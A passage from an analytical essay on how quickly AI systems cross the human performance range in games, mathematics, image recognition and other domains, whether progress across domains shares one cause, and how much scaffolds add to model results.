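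The evidence for draughts is weaker still. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) measures from a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 to the 1994 match from which Tinsley withdrew. It is unclear how well Samuel's program played, and part of the case that it had reached beginner level is a story that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it. By 1962 the program had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut, so AI Impacts gives a minimum of 33 years.

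Go programs could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years to cross the human range, because the date they entered it is uncertain. The first program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs played better than human beginners, but they seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, justifies the end date of 2017 by citing a version of AlphaGo from that October that won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. She argues that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have won more than half. This assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. That is usually reasonable, although KataGo's losses to its adversaries are an exception.

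The period measured for StarCraft starts with one game and ends with its sequel. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) cites private conversations with developers for the claim that a program could beat new players as soon as the original game came out in 1998. AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II, and in December 2018 it beat a professional who seems to have finished that year's championship circuit in 13th place. The twenty years between these events therefore cover only part of the human range.

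The three years for ImageNet start in 2012, when the network AlexNet passed the median human score in an informal test. Five AI Impacts staff and friends labelled photographs with no time limit and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Machines had matched the lowest of the five scores a year earlier, since *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives the 2011 contest winner an error rate of 26%. That analysis instead sets beginner level at twice the trained person's error rate and superhuman level at half the trained person's rate, which gives four years, from 2013 to 2017.

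Doctors use images to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye from high blood sugar. Machines started near the top of the human range at this task. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a crossing time of about ten years, but the first and last systems date from 1996 and 2016, which are 20 years apart, so the table uses the dates.

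| Grader | Diseased cases detected | Healthy cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 eye specialists | 82% | 95% |
| First system, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| A system from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Google's system, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The 2007 system scored worse than the 1996 system on both measures, probably because its images were harder or its reference diagnoses stricter. These results do not form a trend. An expert-level result in one study also did not show that the field as a whole had reached that level. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images from US veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of diseased cases, and most did no better than human graders.

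### Steady progress can look sudden

The choice of scale affects how abrupt a crossing appears. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so equal improvements in a system do not produce equal changes in its score. Researchers often convert a success rate p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a system's log-odds rise by one unit every six months.

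| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The underlying gain is steady, but accuracy rises by 22 percentage points in the first year, 46 in the second and 22 in the third. The machine crosses the human range in one year if a beginner scores 27% and the best person 73%, but takes three years if they score 5% and 95%.

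Elo ratings are log-odds on a different scale, with 174 rating points to one unit of log-odds, so chess can be roughly compared with ImageNet. The human range in chess, from 800 to 2882, covers about 12 units. On ImageNet, the range from the median untrained person (81% right) to the trained one (94.9%) covers only 1.5 units, about an eighth as much. Machines improved by about 0.25 units a year in chess and 0.45 on ImageNet, which is less than twice as fast. They therefore took 49 years to cross the human range in chess and three on ImageNet mostly because the chess range is wider.

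The calculation wrongly treats a chess opponent and a set of photographs as equivalent tests, but it does explain why the ImageNet figure is so small. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. If the task had a century of tournaments and professional coaching behind it, the best people might be much further ahead of the untrained, and machines would have taken longer to pass them.

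Chess also shows that machines' rate of progress need not change when they pass the best humans. The best programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until July 2020. Progress looks slightly different when measured by the handicap an engine can give a top player and still win. According to Astral Codex Ten, a one-pawn handicap cancelled the machines' lead when they first overtook people. It now takes 2.4 pawns, with the third pawn taking somewhat longer than the first two.

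### The rise on FrontierMath

Scores have recently climbed most steeply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% in July 2025 and a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Between those scores, GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

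The first and last scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored only about 62% on the old set. The early models probably deserved somewhat higher scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

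The test conditions changed in other ways too. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old limit, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch AI had tested GPT-5 Pro by hand, through the ordinary web application, with web search switched on.

None of this comes close to explaining the whole rise. The score went from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, an increase of more than six units of log-odds. Raising the first score to 8%, to allow for a ceiling of 62%, reduces that increase by only about half a unit. The top score is imprecise, since 97.6% matches 40 right answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 95%. Scores also rise more steeply on problems of similar difficulty than on a mixed set, because a model that can solve one of the similar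 problems can soon solve most of the others.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, along with their solutions, which could have inflated its models' scores. There was no sign of this with GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

Epoch AI gives no human baseline, so strictly speaking the rise is not a crossing of the human range. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days or weeks. The problems cover many branches, so one mathematician might solve very few, while a team with a specialist for every problem might score close to 100%. Without a human score, we cannot tell whether machines passed the best individual at 10%, at 50% or before the benchmark existed.

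The percentage also depends heavily on which problems Epoch AI chose. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems that nobody had solved, taken from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to produce proofs that a computer could check, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly finished Tier 4, scored 3% on this set.

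### What forecasters expected of the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems, and a high enough total earns a gold medal. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five, just enough for gold. Few people had expected this result.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about long-term risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

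| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

General pessimism about technology does not explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But better language models contributed to all four AI results, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

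Christiano and Yudkowsky had stated their own probabilities a few months before the tournament. They wanted an event on which their views of AI progress gave different predictions, and chose an AI system winning gold at an International Math Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Developers had to build the system before the contest, and it had to work under time limits similar to the students'. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* explains that Christiano started below 4% and raised his estimate after studying past problems and medal thresholds.

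No money was at stake. A prediction market on the question settled as "yes", with Christiano's agreement. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so under the simplest rule an observer should double the odds that Yudkowsky's judgment was better. Without a gold medal, an observer following that rule would have lowered those odds by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84). Christiano had already conceded that an observer might reasonably change their mind much less than the rule implies, because neither man had thought about the olympiad for long.

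Yudkowsky came out ahead, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem. In 2025 that was problem 6, and neither company's system solved it.

### What a surprise shows about jumps

An event is a surprise if it differs from someone's forecast and a discontinuity if it departs from the earlier trend, so a surprise can occur without a discontinuity. Suppose a system is at 5% and a forecaster expects its log-odds to rise by one unit every 18 months. The forecaster then expects it to be at about 28% after three years. If the log-odds instead rise by one unit every six months, the system will be at about 95%. The result would astonish the forecaster, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

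The olympiad result looks similar. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of every problem. In 2025 he rated five of the six at 25 or below and the sixth at 50, a rating only two other problems have received since 2000. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and Google's specialised program AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

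Models publicly available before the contest were not far behind either. With several attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned much of the credit on two others. Epoch AI sees reliability as the main advance, because the winning systems produced five complete proofs with only one submission per problem.

A medal threshold can also make a small gain look large. AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes, and five were enough for gold a year later. Christiano had expected luck to play a role, because he thought at least one of four contests was fairly likely to have problems that suited machines. In 2025, five of the problems were unusually easy as a set, which gave AI systems a better chance of gold than in a typical year.

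In 2022 most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and anyone who did the same should now expect faster progress. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He said it might also raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, because success would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on slow, smooth improvement in machine learning.

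But he did not think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. This fits his general argument that jumps are most likely on neglected tasks. A better test would be a sudden gain in a field where many companies had competed for years and published regular results.

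### Whether crossing times have shortened

Recent figures seldom start at beginner level, so the fair comparison is with the upper part of the older crossings. At their average rate of improvement, chess programs needed about 16 years to go from professional level (a rating of 2200) to the highest human rating. In limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years from an above-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. An unbeatable program is a very demanding end point, however. The crossing took only about ten years if it ended with Polaris, a program built in 2007 that beat a team of six professionals.

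In competitive programming, OpenAI's systems went from the middle of the field at the school olympiad in 2024 to first place in both AtCoder finals in 2026. The two contests have different entrants, but both groups are strong competitors, and two years is far less than the 10 to 18 years machines took in chess and poker. Forecasting bots also closed most of the gap with professional forecasters within a year, though they have not clearly passed them.

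These cases suggest that machines now cross the upper part of the human range faster than they used to, at least where a computer can check the answers, but not how much faster. Part of the change may come from money and computing power, which are far greater now than when small teams wrote chess programs. The cause may not matter to someone planning a career, who mainly needs to know the calendar time, but it does matter in judging whether the human range is narrow, since ten times the effort could shorten a crossing without making the range any smaller.

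Lists of completed crossings also make recent crossings look faster on average than they are. Suppose half of all crossings take five years and half take 30, and that this never changes. For crossings that began in 1960, a list compiled in 2026 would include both kinds, with an average of 17.5 years. For those that began in 2010, it would include only the fast half, so the average would appear to have fallen to five years. Real lists have the same bias because they leave out slow tasks that are still unfinished, such as general manual dexterity.

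The organisers of a fair test would have to choose its tasks before anyone knew how well machines would do, and keep reporting results on tasks where machines stalled. They would fix both ends of the human range in advance, such as the median and the best of the regular entrants to a contest. They would test each new system on fresh problems under the same rules, often enough to distinguish a jump from a steep rise, and record how much computing power it used. They would also report log-odds or ratings beside the percentages. Programming contests are the easiest place to start, because the platforms already rate people on a single scale and publish new problems all year. Testing each year's leading models from 2022 onwards on the same unpublished problems would give a crossing time that researchers could fairly compare with the time machines took to cross the upper part of the human range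 in chess.

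## Whether different domains advance together

Machines passed the best chess players in about 2006, the best Go players in about 2017 and the best competitive programmers in 2026. These dates may be so far apart because each field needed its own breakthrough, but a single cause could also have produced them if some tasks are harder for machines than others.

### One ability and many difficulties

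Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare AI models that had never taken the same tests. They assumed that each model has one ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The formula has the same shape as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

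Suppose the best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. Three domains have difficulties of 0, 1 and 3, each with a slope of 2, and people score 50% in all of them.

| Domain | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| Difficulty 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Difficulty 3 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

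Machines draw level with people in years 0, 1 and 3, although only one thing is improving and it improves steadily.

The dates also depend on how well people do. If people score h, machines draw level when their ability reaches

C = D + ln(h / (1 − h)) / α

If people scored 88% in the second domain instead of 50%, machines would catch up in year 2 rather than year 1. Machines therefore tend to catch up later on tasks that people do almost perfectly, even if those tasks are no harder for machines than others.

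Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that pace, if two benchmarks had equal slopes and their difficulties differed by 1.1 units, models would reach the same score on them two years apart. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of such units, as they do for IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 may not equal one from 115 to 130. This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts on the scale, but it doesn't affect the argument about dates, because a rising ability passes the benchmarks' difficulties in the same order however the scale is stretched.

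Better evidence on whether there is a common cause is how much of models' performance the single ability score leaves unexplained. If models often do much better in one field and much worse in another than the score predicts, something besides that ability also affects their performance.

### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, since many of the scores came from outside sources that ran different models with different scaffolds.

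Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

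The index makes sense only if different benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on others, almost as consistently across categories as within them.

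But release dates inflate these correlations, as Epoch AI points out, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise over time but are unrelated among models released at the same time. If T is the variance due to release date and W is the variance among models of the same date, and both are the same for each benchmark, the ordinary correlation between the benchmarks is

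T / (T + W)

If T is three times W, the correlation is 0.75. A figure close to the one Epoch AI found could therefore arise even if skill at mathematics was uncorrelated with skill at programming among models of the same age.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what remains after removing the main pattern in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first sum gives every listed benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variance. However, Epoch AI filled in missing scores based on similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than it is.

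The second sum is much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It picks out models that are good at acting on a computer over many steps but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that best fitted this description were all versions of Claude. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a benchmark of software problems and fell short on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

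Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have tended to do better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general index predicts. Anthropic has concentrated on programming, so this pattern suggests that progress in one field doesn't automatically improve the others. The pattern may be fading, though, because Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within a point of the prediction at mathematics, even though recent Claude models still exceed it at software. Either the gains in programming eventually helped with mathematics, or Anthropic began to train harder on mathematics too.

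### A shared ability or a shared budget

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores rise together in both worlds, so they look much the same.

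In the deep world, progress should reach even fields that nobody has focused on, but in the contingent world it would reach only those where someone paid for the data and training, and it would depend on continued investment.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such tasks if general training were enough. But that spending isn't conclusive either, because training on one industry's tasks may also improve performance in others.

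### Task length in different domains

METR measures AI progress by a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human professional needs, which gives very different fields a common unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from existing benchmarks to see whether the fast growth METR had found in software was unusual.

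In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, time horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates websites and ordinary programs, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 50 takes about 23 months to make up, which matches METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. The one-ability model would predict such a delay for a more difficult domain.

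Later results show computer use catching up. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on ordinary computers, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, against a human baseline of about 72%. Longer tasks are still difficult. On OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long workflows, Claude Opus 5 has the top score, 44%, on a leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Because Tesla develops that software separately, this is only weak evidence against a shared cause within general-purpose models, but it does show that money and better computer chips have not made all of AI advance at the same speed.

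Ho and colleagues found that their single ability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. This supports the idea of a general ability, although the models again came from several years.

METR's comparison has gaps that probably make progress look more uniform than it is. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and researchers may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing. The time-horizon measure also works only where longer tasks are harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about videos fell only from 82% for videos under two minutes long to 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so METR did not calculate a meaningful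 horizon for video.

METR still held to its main conclusion in 2026. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If one field's horizon is 1,000 times another's and both double every four months, the field with the shorter horizon is more than three years behind.

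### Clocks and household robots

The unevenness is clearest in tasks that people find trivial. ClockBench tests whether models can read pictures of analogue clocks. According to The Decoder, the best model at its launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. The Decoder also reports that the median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model, and that 61.7% of the clocks could not be read by any model.

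By spring 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4 High, read about 50% correctly, compared with about 90% for people. In log-odds, that is a gain of 1.9, which leaves it 2.2 below the human figure. Part of the gain may come from changes in the testing, because a later list gives the same Gemini model 18.9%. More capable models have since come out, but it is unclear whether they have closed the gap.

The ranking of models on clock reading is evidence that no single ability determines scores in every domain. Low scores alone would not show this, because clocks could simply be hard for machines. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, an older leaderboard, GPT-5 High scored 11.1% and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 32.8%, even though Ho and colleagues rated GPT-5 High among the most capable models of its time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.9%, behind a Qwen model from Alibaba at 39.4%, although Google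 had presented Gemini 3 as the best model on 19 other benchmarks. If one ability determined every score, the more capable models would also read clocks better. Clock reading must depend partly on something else, perhaps how each developer trained its model on images.

A single scale works even less well when it includes people, because a person can be better than a model at one task and worse at another. An ordinary person reads nine clocks out of ten, while GPT-5.4 High read half. But the related GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, and an ordinary person would solve almost none of them.

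Stanford HAI reports that robots have a success rate of 12% on real household tasks and 89.4% on RLBench, which tests how simulated robots handle objects. However, the 12% may come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of household activities that is covered in the same chapter and also runs in simulation. If so, the figures compare long chores with short, well-defined movements rather than real tasks with simulated ones. Either way, robots are far from reliable at housework, and there is little sign so far that progress in language models has closed this gap.

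Performance is also uneven between mathematics and professional work. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but completed only 34.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. Claude Opus 5.5 led that leaderboard with 38.2%. Without a human baseline, these scores don't show that people would do better.

### Whether machines do best where answers are easy to check

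A common explanation for the uneven profile is that developers can train a model much more easily when a computer can check its answers. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best when five conditions hold:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes seconds.
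3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects a "jagged edge" in which AI is much better at tasks that meet these conditions. The cases in the table are a rough test of that prediction.

| Task | How a developer can check an attempt | Where machines stand | Fits the explanation? |
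|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | run hidden tests, in seconds | ahead of the best people | yes |
| Mathematics with definite answers or formal proofs | compare with an answer key or run a proof checker | very high scores on hard problems | yes |
| Forecasting | wait weeks or months for an outcome that depends partly on chance | about level with professionals | yes |
| Household chores | watch a robot try, slowly | often fail | yes |
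| Persuasion by text | hold a conversation with a person and measure the change | ahead of champion debaters | no |
| Reading clocks | compare with a known time, instantly | behind ordinary people in spring 2026 | no |

Clock reading fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation, because a program could draw millions of clock faces and label each with the correct time. Wei's claim is about how easy training would be, so it could still hold if developers have had little reason to try because few customers need a chatbot to read clocks. But then progress depends on demand for the result as well as on easy checking. Easy checking also doesn't explain the dates very well. Chess and Go are about equally easy to check, yet machines passed the best human players in the two games about 11 years apart.

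Persuasion presents the opposite problem, because AI systems changed people's minds more than elite debaters did, even though persuasive messages are hard to test. Each test needs a real listener, and the result is slow and noisy. One possible reason for the AI systems' success is that general training made the models fluent and knowledgeable, and these abilities carried over to persuasion. This would support the idea that advances in different domains share a cause. Another is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may reward convincing writing. The ratings would then have served as a check on persuasiveness, though a poor one. The experiments on persuasion do not separate these explanations.

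Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The change came with reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

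The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If one ability drove every score, faster improvement in that ability should have shown up here too. But WeirdML V2 is also scored automatically, so its steady pace does not support the view that easy checking caused the acceleration elsewhere. It fits better with Epoch AI's suggestion that recent training had not focused on this kind of task. The result is tentative because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

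The larger difficulty is that hardly anyone measures the tasks that matter most to the argument. Wei notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. A field where answers are hard to check rarely has a good benchmark, so machines could be improving there quickly or slowly without anyone recording it.

### Training in one field and testing in another

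Epoch AI suggests creating a benchmark that measures something unusual and seeing whether its scores follow general capability. If they did, a shared ability would be a more likely explanation for domains advancing together, since nobody would have funded work on that task. However, outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would distort the results.

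Epoch AI's existing indices for mathematics and software cannot show whether one field is advancing faster than another, because *Domain-specific ECI* scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can still show that a model is better at mathematics than its general index predicts.

A controlled experiment would be more decisive. A developer could take two copies of one model, give one extra training on programming alone, and test both in other fields. Suppose the trained copy's programming scores imply that its ability rose from 2 to 3. Under the one-ability model, its score on a test of legal work with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1 should then rise from 27% to 50%. A score that stayed at 27% would mean that none of the gain carried over to legal work, while a rise to 38% would mean that about half of it did.

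The developer would have to repeat this with different starting fields, and with targets as varied as negotiation, medical diagnosis and reading clocks. A transfer from programming to mathematics would prove little, since a computer can check the answers in both. If gains carried over almost fully in most directions, a single cause would best explain the common rise in benchmark scores. If gains stayed close to zero outside the field of training, the rise would have to come from many separate efforts that happened to be funded at the same time. Researchers could run the first versions on small open models, but only the large AI companies can repeat the experiment on the most capable ones.

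## Whether the model or the combination does the work

Many of the systems that have outperformed people consist of a model and a scaffold, so a win alone does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI's AtCoder system had only a small scaffold, according to one of its developers, but reports of its victory don't include a score for the model without the scaffold. For some other tasks, researchers have tested one model with and without a scaffold, or several models with the same scaffold.

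### The arguments for systems and for scale

Zaharia and colleagues argued in 2024 that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components, and that this would continue as models improved. Their main reason is cost. Suppose the best model solves 30% of programming contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that takes many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. That figure is plausible if the tests are reliable, because five independent attempts would include a right answer 83% of the time. A team can also redesign a system much faster than it can train a new model. And some customers would pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion, but a single call to a model costs a few cents and gives them no way to pay more for a better answer.

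The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more specifically that gains come from joining neural networks with symbolic tools. Neural networks learn well from messy examples but apply abstract rules unreliably, especially to cases unlike those in their training data. A symbolic program cannot learn to recognise a cat, but it can apply a multiplication rule to numbers of any length. Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that reliable AI would need both. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he cited two new language models as evidence because they did better when they could write and run code. The program that runs the code is a symbolic tool.

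Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the opposing view. It describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a general method that could use far more computing power outperformed these programs. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods outperformed programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton expects computing power to keep getting cheaper, so he expects general methods to keep outperforming programs with designed structure.

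These positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton names two general methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search, and a system that uses both already has several components. He objects to structure that copies how people think about a problem. A program that checks answers by running tests contains almost none of that structure, but a scaffold that makes a model imitate a panel of doctors contains a good deal. Both sides can even cite AlphaGo Zero. It learned Go without human games, as Sutton would recommend, but its developers had built in the tree search, as Marcus pointed out in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

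Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a scaffold when better models arrive. A later model may score as well alone as an earlier model did with its scaffold, but adding a scaffold might still improve the later model's score. Developers have a reason to stop building a scaffold only when adding it brings no further gain.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Search is easy to switch off in Go because the program can play the move its network rates highest. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with and without search in 2016, and did the same with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The two sets of Elo ratings are on roughly the same scale, since both papers give the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, a rating of about 3,140.

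| Program | Network alone | Network with search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1,373 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| Gain from the newer program | 1,538 | 2,295 | |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated almost as high as the complete system that beat Fan Hui, which searched on many machines at once. Search still helped, and it added more rating points to AlphaGo Zero's network than to the earlier system's weaker one, though part of that difference may come from faster chips. By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to check, but the gap is clearly enormous.

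Even the rating of 3,055 owes a lot to search, because the network had trained on the search's choices.

More training can replace some of the search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-type programs on the board game Hex. He found that with ten times as much computing in training, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth as much computing during play. If that rate held down to no search at all, a program that ran 1,600 simulations per move would need roughly 500 times as much training to play as well without them. The rate for Go may differ, but the Hex result explains why developers keep the search, since a little extra computing during play can replace a lot of training.

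### From a proof checker to plain language

Google's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad are better evidence for Sutton's view. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, and people translated the problems into formal languages for them. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method, searched for proofs that the proof checker Lean could verify, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some problems took them up to three days.

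A year later, Stanford HAI reports, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points. It worked entirely in natural language and stayed within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

The seven extra points are weak evidence of greater ability, because they represent one more problem in a year when five of the six were unusually easy as a set. The change of method is more important. Within a year, a general-purpose model had made the translators, the formal language and the separate geometry program unnecessary for a contest of this kind. Zaharia and colleagues had cited AlphaGeometry as an example of a successful compound system.

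Deep Think's score, however, came from a model with several additions. Google DeepMind said that the system explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. It had also received extra training on mathematical problems, and its instructions included general hints about olympiad questions. Google did not publish a score without these additions.

Lean guaranteed that every proof it accepted in 2024 was valid, whereas human graders had to check the 2025 proofs themselves. That is manageable for five answers to school-level problems, but mathematicians may need years to check a proof like the one OpenAI claims for the Navier–Stokes problem. A model may be able to find a long proof without a formal checker, but other people still have a strong reason to want the proof formally checked.

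### Why the gains on ARC-AGI-3 cannot be added

Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of Google's launch of Gemini, when the company reported that the model scored 90.04% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had answered each question 32 times, while GPT-4 had answered from a single prompt containing five example questions. With that simpler method, Gemini scored only 83.7%, below GPT-4.

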